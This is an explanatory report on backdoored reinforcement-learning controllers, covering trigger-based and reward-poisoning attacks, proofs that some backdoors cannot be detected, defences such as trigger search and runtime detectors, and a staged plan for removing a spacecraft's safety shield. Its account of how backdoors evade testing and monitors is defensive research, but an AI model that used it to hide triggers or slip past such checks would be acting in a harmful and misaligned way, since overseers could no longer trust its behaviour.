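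Even an accurate log can miss a *backdoor*, harmful behaviour that the controller learns in training but shows only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. Without the trigger, the controller proposes safe actions and the shield has nothing to block.

### What researchers have shown about backdoors

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a controller can take an attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger appears and still be optimal at its normal task. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) finds that an attack can succeed even when every reward stays within its normal range, so a check for impossible values would not catch it. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers safe reinforcement learning, where training includes explicit safety limits, and describes controllers that respect those limits in normal operation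 but break them when the trigger appears, without losing reward. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a backdoored controller on a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, reached its goal in 89.1% of trials without the trigger and followed the attacker's chosen behaviour in 83.5% of trials with it.

An untampered controller on the same robot reached its goal in 91.1% of trials, two percentage points more often than the tampered one. A tester would need about 3,500 trials of each controller to detect a gap that small reliably. Operators seldom have an untampered copy for comparison, and controllers from two untampered training runs could easily differ by as much.

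Backdoors may be less reliable in practice than these findings suggest. The 2024 proof assumes that the trigger never occurs in normal operation and that training finds the best possible controller. The experiments in the 2024 and 2025 papers took place in simulation. When Huang and colleagues tried three earlier methods on the real robot, the trigger worked in only 21% to 57% of trials, and the method from *SleeperNets* did worst. Camera images and other sensor readings vary more in a real room than in a simulator. Huang and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own, but the results still suggest that success in simulation does not guarantee success on a real robot.

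### How little a clean test rules out

Suppose an operator puts the chance of tampering at 1% before testing. Suppose also that a backdoor's trigger would appear in one test episode in 100,000 and always cause a visible failure. If there is a backdoor, the chance that none of 10,000 test episodes contains the trigger is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%.

Suppose also that an untampered controller would pass every episode. After 10,000 clean episodes, the chance of tampering is

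(0.01 × 0.905) / (0.01 × 0.905 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0091

or about 0.91%. The test has barely changed the operator's estimate. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 231,000 clean episodes.

The table repeats the calculation for other trigger frequencies.

| How often the trigger appears in testing | Chance that 10,000 episodes miss it | Chance of tampering after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 episodes | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
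| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.99% |
| Never | 100% | 1% |

Testing works well against common triggers, but an attacker has no reason to choose one. A rare trigger can also look ordinary. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) studies triggers that combine conditions which are each within the normal range but hardly ever occur together. For the docking craft, that might be a particular combination of distance, speed and sideways drift. A tester who looked only for abnormal readings would miss it.

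The attacker also decides how often the trigger appears in service. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 clean episodes put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000, but only for episodes like those in the test. If any attacker would use the trigger on the craft's first unshielded flight, that flight has about a 0.91% chance of failing, about 30 times the limit. The same-random-draws bound also applies only to the mix of episodes in the log.

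Conservative Bayesian inference does not help, because it assumes the failure rate is the same before and after approval. With a backdoor, the rate can be zero throughout testing and close to 100% on the day the attacker chooses.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if certain assumptions from cryptography hold, in some cases no feasible inspection of a network would reveal a backdoor. In the paper, a malicious company trains a *classifier*, a network that sorts inputs into categories, for a customer.

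"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that any classifier can be backdoored so that a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. This assumes secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

Another result shows that even a tester who also has the network's weights and training data cannot efficiently distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one. The proof covers only two fairly simple kinds of network, and the attacker must control the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that no efficient program can solve some mathematical problems, including problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

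Goldwasser and colleagues argue that backdoors can limit proofs of safety. A backdoored network whose output can flip after a tiny change to any input may be indistinguishable from one that resists all such changes. An efficient proof tool that never approves a vulnerable network would have to reject the backdoored one, and therefore nearly all the resistant ones too, because otherwise its answers could be used to tell the two kinds apart.

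The result concerns classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and it may not carry over unchanged to controllers that learn from rewards and act over many steps. The attacker must also run the training or modify the finished network. An attacker who can only corrupt the data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think such an attack would probably be detectable. The original attack also requires small, precise changes to the input, which sensor noise on a spacecraft would probably spoil unless the attacker could edit the digital readings directly.

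Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, limits the danger further for backdoors planted only through the labels on training examples. If a network can learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers, a defender with the network's weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot keep the rule secret the way one can keep a cryptographic key secret. The argument also applies to corrupted preference data, which developers use to derive rewards for language models. Kaneko's experiments used language models with seven to nine billion parameters.

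This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident. Kaneko distinguishes working out the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only working out the rule. An operator with 10,000 clean episodes and no known trigger has nothing to learn the rule from.

### When the shield is independent of the signal

A shield remains useful against a tampered controller if the tampering could not affect the shield. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) describes shields that designers compute from a written safety rule and a model of how the machine moves. This computation does not use the training rewards, so poisoning them leaves the shield unchanged. The shield will block full thrust near the target whether the controller proposes it because of poor training or a trigger.

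How strongly a shield protects depends on how engineers verified the shield. A proof that covers every possible action also covers a malicious controller's actions, but tests with random actions may miss a gap that a triggered controller would use.

Some shields are themselves built from data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that engineers may build a shield from formal analysis or from experience, and that some systems train a *recovery policy*, a backup controller that takes over near danger. If the shield and the controller learn from the same records, one alteration can corrupt both. A mask predicted by the controller's own network is especially doubtful, since a trigger could change both the predicted mask and the chosen action. A shield calculated from simulator runs is no safer if the attacker also controlled the simulator.

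In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) study recordings from several sensors, some in protected storage and others open to arbitrary changes. They prove that altered recordings from one machine can be identical to honest recordings from another, so no one can reliably detect the alteration from the data alone. Knowing that the attacker changed only one sensor's recordings does not remove the problem. If a safety limit applies to a measurement whose recordings were unprotected, no one can guarantee from the data that a controller will respect the limit, because the controller would break it on some machine that fits the data.

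Shinohara and colleagues recommend protecting the recordings of every measurement that a hard safety limit uses. For a docking shield built from data, that means both distance and speed. Their proofs cover linear systems and an attacker with complete knowledge, and assume that live sensor readings have not been tampered with. They also point out that it may be possible to detect tampering with the recordings when engineers already know how the sensors relate to the machine's state. This gives a docking shield derived from orbital mechanics an advantage over one derived from old flight recordings.

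Independence also matters during operation. Huang and colleagues' trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which appeared in the robot's camera images but did not affect its laser range sensor. One behaviour the attacker chose was driving straight at an obstacle. A shield that used only the laser sensor could probably have stopped the robot in time, although the experiment did not include one. A shield that relied on the same camera might have missed the danger. Neither shield would have blocked another chosen behaviour, coming to a full stop, because stopping breaks no collision rule.

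### What removing the shield might expose

An independent shield may be the only part of the system that the tampering did not affect. Removing it would let the machine carry out whatever the controller had learned to do. This is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have removed a shield from a deliberately poisoned controller.

After suddenly switching off the shield, Carr and colleagues found that the controller had become over-reliant on it. The inference combines this finding with the results of the backdoor studies, but neither shows how shielded training and tampering interact.

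Training under a mask might partly protect a controller from tampering. The controller cannot choose a forbidden action during training, so an attacker who alters only the rewards may be unable to teach it that action. That protection might fail if the attacker can alter stored experience. In the 2025 study by Rathbun and colleagues, the attack changed recorded actions after each episode had ended. The altered actions never took place in the simulator, so a shield there could not have blocked them.

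An experiment could resolve this by training controllers on clean and poisoned signals, with and without a shield, and then running all four groups unshielded with the trigger present. Until someone runs it, an operator should not assume that a shield used in training prevented a backdoor.

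## Checking and repairing a controller whose training may have been tampered with

Running more test episodes rarely settles whether a controller's training was tampered with, because tests can't reveal a trigger that never appears in them. The operator should first check the training records to find out what the controller learned from and who could have changed it. If the records are missing or look wrong, the operator can retrain the controller, try to repair it, or add a runtime detector. Of these, only retraining on a verified training signal brings the operator much closer to removing the shield.

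### Tracing the training signal

How much an operator can check depends on who trained the controller. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* considers two cases. In the first, one organisation trains the controller and another deploys it. In the second, a single organisation does both, and an insider, such as a malicious employee, alters the rewards or the simulator. An operator who bought a finished controller may have only its weights, but one who trained it in-house can list everything that shaped it: the reward code, the simulator, the stored experience, the training software, any starting weights, any other controllers it trained against, and the final weights. For each item, the operator should find out where it came from, who could change it and when.

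The list must be this long because some attackers don't change the reward code. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) cites one attack that manipulates the buffer where training software holds recent experience and another that edits the finished weights without using any data. A third works through other controllers or simulator components from a supplier.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It can reveal later changes to the file because changing a single number in the file changes the code. If engineers record the hash of the final weights when training ends, and another team stores it, the operator can confirm that the machine is running those same weights. The hash provides no evidence that the weights were sound when training ended.

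The operator should also recalculate the rewards. The docking reward follows a written rule, so if a separate system recorded the craft's position and velocity, a short program can apply the rule to that record and compare the results with the rewards used in training. The program should check every reward, because if an attacker altered one in 10,000, a random check of 1,000 would miss all the altered ones about 90% of the time.

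Checking the penalties also requires the shield's own log, because a penalty is due only if the shield intervened. In the earlier example, only a comparison with a shield log kept on another computer would reveal the missing penalties.

The rewards can also be correct when the recorded states or actions are false. To check the states and actions, an engineer can load each recorded starting state into a trusted copy of the simulator, apply the recorded actions and disturbances, and see whether the craft follows the recorded path. Data from a real machine need to be compared with readings from a different instrument, because a reward recalculated from the same faulty range finder will match the original. Shinohara and colleagues proved that altered recordings can look exactly like unaltered ones, which is a good reason to insist on a measurement that the attacker could not reach.

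If the two sets of records match, the operator can lower the estimated chance of tampering, unless one person could have altered both. A mismatch may come from an ordinary bug rather than tampering, but the remedy for either is to correct the signal and train again.

Retraining should start from new random weights. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with several others, including retraining, and some backdoors survived retraining. In the Atari game Breakout, a trigger cut the controller's score from 445 to 33, and retraining raised the triggered score to 309. In Pong, retraining raised the triggered score only from 2.1 to 3.0, compared with 16.9 without a trigger. The retraining presumably started from the backdoored weights, since a controller trained only on clean data would not have learned to respond to the trigger.

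Developers can reconsider removing the shield after training a controller from scratch on a verified signal. This is a new controller, so it needs its own on/off test and intervention count.

### Training on rewards that may be wrong

Sometimes an operator has to train on rewards that nobody can verify. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes a method for this situation. The method assumes that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible, which lets the defender work out what the true rewards could have been.

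Suppose the docking craft faces a single decision with three options, and an attacker wants it to choose full thrust. The attacker needs full thrust to beat each of the other two options by at least 0.1, and makes the smallest change that achieves this, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Option | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full thrust | 0.00 | 0.55 |
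| Brake | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Coast | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A defender who sees only the altered rewards, but knows the margin of 0.1, can infer what the true rewards might be. The reward for braking is exactly 0.1 below the reward for full thrust, as it would be after a minimal attack, so the attacker may have lowered the first and raised the second. The reward for coasting is 0.25 below the reward for full thrust, so a minimal attacker had no need to change it. The plausible true rewards are therefore 0.55 − *a* for full thrust, 0.45 + *a* for braking and 0.30 for coasting, where *a* is at least zero.

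The method then looks for the controller with the best worst case:

max over controllers of [min over plausible rewards of the controller's average reward]

If a controller chose full thrust more often than braking, a large enough *a* would make its average reward arbitrarily low. The chosen controller must therefore brake at least as often as it uses full thrust. Among controllers that meet this constraint, the one with the highest altered reward chooses each action half the time and averages 0.50 under both the altered and true rewards. The true average is zero for a controller that maximizes the altered reward without this constraint and 1.00 for one that always brakes.

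In tasks with many steps, the calculation uses how often a controller visits each state and takes each action there. A computer can still solve it efficiently. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting controller scores at least as well on the true rewards as on the altered ones. In a four-state example, trusting the altered rewards gave a true score of −0.42, and their method gave 0.03. The best possible score was 0.34. If the defender does not know the margin, the method considers every margin up to a chosen limit.

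The guarantee covers average reward, not safety. In the docking example, the robust controller still commands full thrust half the time, which no operator would accept near the target. The guarantee also fails if the attacker changes the rewards more than necessary. If the attacker had cut the reward for braking to 0.20, no option would be exactly 0.1 below the best one, so the method would treat the altered rewards as genuine and choose full thrust every time.

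Banihashem and colleagues show that in some tasks, even against a minimal attacker, their controller can in the worst case get a lower true score than the attacker's target policy. Their theory assumes a finite set of states and an attacker who changes only the rewards, so it does not apply to one who also inserts a trigger into the recorded observations. They mention other robust learners that tolerate arbitrary changes, but only in a limited number of episodes. Robust training can limit the damage from rewards that nobody can verify, but a controller trained this way should keep its shield.

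### Filtering what the controller observes

An operator who cannot retrain the controller may try to stop triggers from reaching it. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed a way to do this without knowing the trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* explains that a program first collects observations from runs known to be free of triggers and calculates the main directions in which they vary, which together form a "safe subspace". In operation, the program projects each new observation onto this subspace, keeping the part that lies along those directions and discarding the rest.

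Suppose one corner of a camera image is black in every clean run. If an attacker places a white square there, the projection turns the corner black again. If *s* is the normal observation, *t* is the trigger's change to it and *P* is the projection, then *P*(*s* + *t*) = *P*(*s*) whenever *t* lies entirely outside the safe subspace. The controller then receives the same input with or without the trigger, so it acts the same way. The method's guarantee therefore depends on the trigger lying outside the subspace and on having enough clean observations to estimate the subspace accurately.

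The 2024 paper tested that condition in Breakout, where the player knocks out tiles with a ball. The projection worked when the trigger was a small white square in the corner of the screen, but it failed when the trigger was a missing tile in a position that normal play would almost never produce. Missing tiles are common in the game, so the safe subspace has to include them. Changing the number of directions in the subspace made little difference.

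The projection would probably do nothing for the docking craft. The craft's observation has six numbers, all of which vary in normal flight, so the safe subspace would include every direction. A trigger made from a rare combination of distance, speed and sideways drift would pass through unchanged.

Later tests gave different results on how well the method handles even simple triggers. Chen and colleagues tried it on shortened games of Breakout. With the trigger present, the controller scored 16.3 unprotected and 21.5 with the projection. Without the trigger, the unprotected controller scored 22.9. Yu and colleagues found that in full games the method raised the score with the trigger from 33 to 221, but cut the score without it from 445 to 212. The two teams used different set-ups, which may explain the difference.

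Even where the projection works, it has to process every observation for as long as the controller operates. An operator who removed the shield and relied on the projection would still have to maintain a runtime component, and that component would not check whether the controller's actions were safe.

The 2024 paper also tried to detect triggers from the network's internal activity. In a grid world with patches of lava, the trigger was a cross of lava squares. Simple classifiers trained only on clean episodes flagged up to 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. This approach requires access to the network's internals, which the supplier of a finished controller may not provide.

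### Searching for the trigger

A tester can also search for the trigger directly. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for two-player games in which the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. They froze the suspect controller and trained an opponent to reduce its reward. After each attempt, the opponent stayed still for about 50 steps while they measured the controller's performance. A controller that does unusually badly against a motionless opponent has probably just encountered its trigger. They repeated the search with many random seeds because the starting position can affect whether a trigger works.

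To repair the controller, they continued its training on a mixture of normal episodes and episodes containing the moves they had found. They report that this improved the win rate by at least 3% over an earlier fine-tuning method, which had left some of the backdoor behaviour in place. But the repair can target only the triggers the search finds. Chen and colleagues reran the search on a simulated humanoid robot with 1,000 episodes per seed and found a trigger for 60.9% of seeds. They note that the original paper reported 80% with 3,000 episodes.

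If the search finds a trigger, the operator has a clear reason to keep the shield. If it finds none, or the repair removes the one it found, undetected triggers may remain, so the result is weak support for removing the shield.

### Detectors for use in operation

Three defences published in 2026 leave the controller's weights unchanged and try to catch a backdoor as it activates. BehaviorGuard and *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) look for unusual behaviour, while Plan2Cleanse searches for triggers in advance and then watches for them. *PolicyGuard* assumes less access to the controller than BehaviorGuard does. The results in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three defences.

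| Defence | What it measures | Access needed | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | Changes in action probabilities | Action probabilities and clean runs | 88–92% of triggered episodes in competitive games | 1% of clean episodes |
| PolicyGuard | How unfamiliar each observation and action is | Observations, actions and a clean environment | 75–80% of triggered steps under a recent attack | About 10% of clean steps |
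| Plan2Cleanse | Whether a sequence of inputs makes the controller fail | Queries to the controller and a simulator | A trigger found with 73.5–99.7% of seeds | No triggers reported on untampered controllers |

BehaviorGuard compares the probability the controller assigns to each action with that action's average probability in clean runs. It divides each difference by the standard deviation, squares the result, adds up the squares and halves the total. For example, the docking controller might normally give full thrust a probability of 5%, coasting 35% and braking 60%, with standard deviations of 2, 10 and 10 percentage points. If those probabilities change to 15%, 35% and 50%, the score is ½(5² + 0² + 1²) = 13, compared with an average of about 1.5 in clean runs.

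Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard against image patches, opponents' moves, triggers spread over several steps, and the 2025 attack by Rathbun and colleagues that keeps every reward within its normal range. In four Atari games, a case with a backdoor scored higher than a clean one more than 90% of the time (an area under the curve above 0.90). They have not tested attackers who deliberately keep the score low. An updated controller may also need a new set of clean baselines.

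When the score stays high for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing about half of the controller's actions. In Breakout, this raised the game score with the trigger present from 33 to 518. A docking craft could exceed its speed limit before the first correction. With one-second steps, four seconds of full thrust would take it from 0.38 to 0.71 m/s, and the limit at 100 metres is about 0.41 m/s. The replacement could also be unsafe, because it is whichever action was most common at the same time step in clean runs, regardless of where the craft is now. BehaviorGuard would therefore need a shield to check its corrections, so adding it does not justify removing the existing shield.

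PolicyGuard uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, and does not need the action probabilities. The model learns from 20,000 clean episodes, so its uncertainty should be higher in unfamiliar situations. To assess a step before the episode ends, PolicyGuard attaches the endings of recorded clean episodes to the history so far and combines the resulting uncertainties.

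PolicyGuard's area under the curve averaged 0.856 for image-patch triggers and 0.859 for triggers based on opponents' moves. Guo and Huang also tested backdoors in which a separate program takes control when the trigger appears. PolicyGuard did slightly better on these, while several older methods did no better than chance. Against Rathbun and colleagues' 2025 attack, PolicyGuard gave false alarms on about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, a 230-step docking would produce about 23 false alarms, and operators would soon ignore them or switch the detector off.

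In two of the games, attackers who tried to keep PolicyGuard's uncertainty low either failed to plant a working backdoor or noticeably harmed the controller's normal performance. This is encouraging, but the accompanying proof relies on the assumption that triggered steps lie further from the clean examples in the model's internal representation, which may not hold for a trigger made of ordinary-looking conditions. A genuine emergency could also raise the alarm because it is unfamiliar. Guo and Huang present PolicyGuard only as a detector, so another component has to supply a safe action after each alarm. An action shield could do this, which is a reason to keep it.

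Plan2Cleanse starts before deployment, searching for triggers with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries sequences of inputs in a simulator and concentrates on extending those that most reduce the controller's reward. It found a trigger with 99.7% of seeds on the simulated humanoid and 94.6% on a simulated ant robot, compared with about 60% on each for PolicyCleanse. Chen and colleagues also tested it on image patches in Atari games and on a simulated mobile network. For network controllers that rarely responded to their triggers, it succeeded with 73.5% of seeds, compared with 12.1% for PolicyCleanse.

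In operation, Plan2Cleanse checks whether an input resembles a trigger that the search has already found. If so, it simulates alternative actions a few steps ahead and chooses the best. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the 47.0% of an untampered controller. The ant's win rate was 31.3%, lower than the 40.3% after PolicyCleanse's repair. Each corrected action took about 2,000 simulated steps for these robots, which may be too many for a small onboard computer.

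Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers, and the runtime check does not protect against any that the search misses. The search is therefore better at showing that a shield is needed than that it can be removed. If the search finds inputs that make the docking craft crash, the operator has to address that danger whether an attacker planted it or the controller learned badly.

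Replacing a shield with one of these detectors would still leave the operator with a component to run, maintain and recalibrate. It would also replace a rule that blocks every forbidden action with a statistical test that misses some. A detector is more useful alongside the shield, because it may catch harmful behaviour that the safety rule allows. The TurtleBot3 backdoor that brought the robot to a full stop broke no collision rule, but a detector might have flagged the stop as unusual.

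## Deciding on removal and carrying it out in stages

After testing the controller, estimating its unshielded risk and checking its training records, an operator still has to decide whether removing the shield is worth that risk. If an accident would damage only property, the operator can compare the money saved with the cost of the extra accidents. If an accident could hurt people, limits on risk apply before any such comparison.

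### When removal pays

Removing the shield pays only if

yearly saving > *c*[(1 − *p*)*u* + *pt* − *s*]

Here *c* is the cost of an accident and *p* is the chance that someone tampered with the controller's training. The other letters are yearly accident rates: *u* for a clean controller without the shield, *t* for a tampered controller without the shield, and *s* with the shield on. The square brackets contain the expected number of extra accidents per year, and multiplying by *c* gives their expected cost.

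Suppose the docking shield costs $200,000 a year to run and maintain, and a collision would cost $50 million. Without the shield, a clean controller would crash once in 1,000 years on average (*u* = 0.001), and a tampered one would have a 50% chance of crashing each year (*t* = 0.5). With the shield, the craft would crash once in 10,000 years (*s* = 0.0001). If the operator is certain that nobody tampered with the training, removing the shield saves $200,000 a year and adds an expected loss of $45,000, so removal pays. If the probability of tampering (*p*) is 1%, the added loss is about $294,500 a year and the shield should stay. The break-even value of *p* is about 0.6%.

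At *p* = 1%, the possibility of tampering accounts for $250,000 of the added loss, so more tests of ordinary behaviour will hardly change the decision. In the earlier example, 10,000 clean test episodes reduced the chance of tampering only from 1% to 0.91%, which would leave the added loss at about $272,000. Checking the training records could reduce that chance much further. If it brought *p* down to 0.1%, the added loss would fall to about $70,000 and removal would pay.

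The formula uses the same *s* for clean and tampered controllers, which is reasonable only if the shield is sound and the tampering could not have affected it. If the tampering might have affected the shield too, the machine may be unsafe even with the shield on, and the operator should stop using the machine.

Comparing averages also assumes that the operator could absorb the loss. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50 million has the same average cost as a certain loss of $50,000, but only the first could bankrupt a small company. Operating a fleet increases the possible loss, because identical controllers share the same backdoor and one trigger could crash them all on the same day.

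### Limits on risk to people

*Reducing risks, protecting people*, a 2001 document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives guideline limits on an individual's yearly risk of death from an activity. The limits are 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable, although employers must still reduce it where reasonably practicable. HSE (2025) is reviewing its related guidance for inspectors but does not intend to change these principles.

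Removing a shield could save money and still be unacceptable because of the risk to people. Suppose a factory machine has the same accident rates as the docking craft, and every accident would kill the same worker. Without the shield, a clean controller puts that worker exactly at the 1-in-1,000 limit, and a 1% chance of tampering raises the risk to about 6 in 1,000. If the person at risk were a member of the public, even a controller that was certainly clean would put them at ten times the limit for the public.

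A risk below these limits may still be too high. British law requires operators to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable") cites a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, who proposed counting risks to workers up to three times over, low risks to the public about twice and higher ones about ten times. These multipliers have no legal force, but they can change the answer considerably. If the whole $50 million represented harm to people, a multiplier of three would reduce the break-even *p* from 0.6% to about 0.09%. With a multiplier of ten, the shield would stay even if *p* were zero.

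Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, accepts in *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) that removing an existing protection may occasionally be justified, for example because it now costs much more to maintain, other controls provide most of the same protection, it interferes with another control, or it was never needed. ONRSR does not accept removal to cut operating costs unless the operator has considered whether keeping the protection is reasonably practicable. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* similarly rules out accepting a less protected option because it is significantly cheaper.

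An operator who argues that the controller has learned to be safe is relying on training to replace the shield. This is reasonable if the training signal has been verified. Otherwise, the operator would be replacing a working protection with one that somebody may have sabotaged.

### How uncertain *p* and *t* are

Tests can put a limit on *u*, but they provide little evidence about *p*. The chance of tampering depends on who could reach the training system, what they might gain, and how thoroughly anyone has checked the records. Two careful assessors could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Estimating *t* is no easier, because it depends on what an attacker has chosen to do.

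ONR expects operators to test how much their conclusions depend on uncertain numbers. A good way to do this here is to calculate the break-even *p* for several values of *t* and check whether the evidence supports a lower *p*.

| Yearly accident rate of a tampered controller (*t*) | Break-even chance of tampering (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.62% |
| 1 | 0.31% |

When *t* is 0.5, removal makes sense only if the operator believes that fewer than about one in 160 controllers with this training history would be tampered with. If estimates of *p* fall on both sides of the break-even value, the shield should stay. ONRSR likewise recommends assuming that a protection is worth having unless there is a compelling case against it.

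A crash may also cost more if somebody causes it deliberately, because an attacker could wait until the craft approached the most valuable target. If a deliberate crash cost twice as much as an accidental one, the break-even *p* would halve to 0.31%.

A year of safe flying without the shield does not rule out tampering either. If a tampered controller had an even chance of crashing each year, a year without a crash would reduce *p*, the probability of tampering, from 1% to about 0.5%. But an attacker who can choose the date may wait longer, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

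Even *u* can be harder to establish than it appears in the worked case. A craft that docks ten times a year needs a crash rate below 1 in 10,000 dockings to keep *u* at 0.001. Showing this by the 3/*n* rule takes 30,000 simulated dockings without a crash. With only 10,000 crash-free dockings, the operator can claim no better than *u* = 0.003, which lowers the break-even *p* to about 0.2%.

### Five stages of withdrawal

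If removal still looks worthwhile, the operator should withdraw the shield in stages and be ready to return to an earlier stage. California's 2026 rules for self-driving vehicles take this approach, with a human safety driver as the shield. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply for commercial deployment. Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, and manufacturers must prepare a safety case.

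If a certain kind of crash never happens in 50,000 miles, its rate is probably below about one in 17,000 miles. This is useful evidence about minor collisions but very weak evidence about fatal ones, so the decision has to rest mainly on the safety case. The state can revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define, according to Inside Global Tech. An operator withdrawing a shield should write down more specific stop conditions before each stage begins, while nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result.

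The table gives an example plan for a craft that docks ten times a year. A machine that runs continuously could provide much more evidence at each stage.

| Stage | Evidence needed to start | Minimum length | Who approves | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active shield with logging | Tests of the shield with scripted unsafe commands | 10 dockings | Operations manager | The shield misses a violation, or two dockings involve interventions |
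| Looser threshold | A passed on/off test, and evidence that most interventions were unnecessary | 10 dockings | A safety engineer outside the controller team | The craft breaks the looser limit, or uses the extra freedom in ways the simulation did not predict |
| Logging without blocking in a limited domain | The full case for removal, including signal checks, and another way to stop the craft | 20 trial approaches | A safety board and the owner of anything the craft could hit | The log shows an unsafe action that the simulation did not predict |
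| Disconnection with quick reinstatement | An explanation for every unsafe action in the log, and a rehearsed procedure for switching the shield back on | 20 dockings | The same board, renewing its approval each year | A near miss, or any change that voids the approval |
| Physical removal | No unresolved problems while disconnected, and a repeat of the system tests with the shield's parts taken out | Permanent, with a yearly review | The same board and any regulator involved | The same events, but the craft stops flying until engineers refit the shield |

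The target's owner has to approve the removal because the craft's operator keeps the $200,000 while the target's owner may bear much of the damage. On railways, ONRSR similarly objects when a train operator relaxes a protection at the track owner's expense without a documented agreement.

#### Active shield with logging

Ten dockings can't show that the crash rate is below 1 in 10,000, because even if all ten go well, the true rate could be as high as about 26%. The estimate has to come from simulation, and the flights are used to check whether the real craft behaves as the simulation predicted.

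Suppose the simulation predicts an intervention in 12 of every 10,000 dockings. If the prediction is right, the chance of any intervention in ten flights is about 1.2%, so one is enough to justify an investigation. The chance of interventions in two of the ten is about 1 in 15,000, so if that happens, the operator should stop and find out what is wrong with the simulation.

#### Looser threshold

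Relaxing the limit slightly shows what the controller does with more freedom. For the docking craft, the operator could raise the speed limit at 100 metres from about 0.41 to 0.61 m/s, provided the craft can still brake in time. The flights show how the controller handles higher speeds only if it sometimes exceeds the old limit. If it never does, the operator learns only that it didn't need the extra freedom.

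The Snake shield built by Könighofer and colleagues measures each action's risk relative to the safest action available, so it always allows at least one action, even when every action is dangerous. An operator who loosens a shield like this should therefore log each action's absolute risk as well as its distance from the threshold.

#### Logging without blocking

Logging without blocking exposes the machine to the full risk straight away, so the operator needs the complete case for removal before this stage begins.

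This requirement applies even to a short trial. HSE's example is a guard on a machine's moving parts, which must be in place however briefly anyone uses the machine. ONR likewise does not generally accept an increase in risk just because it is temporary, including an increase from disconnecting a safety system.

The operator can reduce the danger by first having the craft practise docking with an empty point in space, using distances calculated from its navigation data, so that a failed approach would hit nothing. If the worst outcome were then a $1 million loss, the added expected loss at *p* = 1% would be less than $6,000 a year. But these runs would not test the range finder against a real target or reveal a trigger that depended on the target's appearance. The next trials should therefore use a real target with nobody aboard.

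#### Disconnection with quick reinstatement

The operator should normally wait until a docking is over before switching the shield back on to protect the next one. By the time a person notices a problem, the craft may already be moving too fast for the shield's guarantee to apply, and a sudden correction might make matters worse. The crew therefore needs a rehearsed abort manoeuvre for a docking that goes wrong.

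Engineers also have to keep the shield's software up to date while the shield is off. After each flight, they can run it on the ground with the recorded positions, speeds and commands to see which actions it would have blocked. This frees the flight computer, continues the record of unsafe actions, and shows whether the shield still works with the current equipment.

#### Physical removal

Disconnecting the shield may already provide most of the saving, so the operator should work out how much more removing its code and hardware would save. An extra $20,000 a year, for example, may not justify losing the ability to restore the shield within minutes. The engineers should also keep a copy of the shield and its tests, and check which other procedures and protections depend on it, as Browns Ferry had to do.

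### What voids the approval

Approval to run without the shield applies only to a specific controller, machine, and set of conditions, and four kinds of change should void it.

- **Retraining.** This includes small updates, and each one also gives an attacker another opportunity to tamper.
- **Changed sensors or plant.** A new range finder, a heavier payload or a weaker thruster can alter what the controller observes or what its commands do. Software updates that change the timing of commands count too.
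- **A new operating domain.** Dockings with a different target, from a greater distance or along a new approach path need their own evidence, as the Ariane 5 failure showed.
- **Doubt about the training signal.** This includes a break-in at the supplier, a mismatch in the hash of the weights, or missing penalties in the training records.

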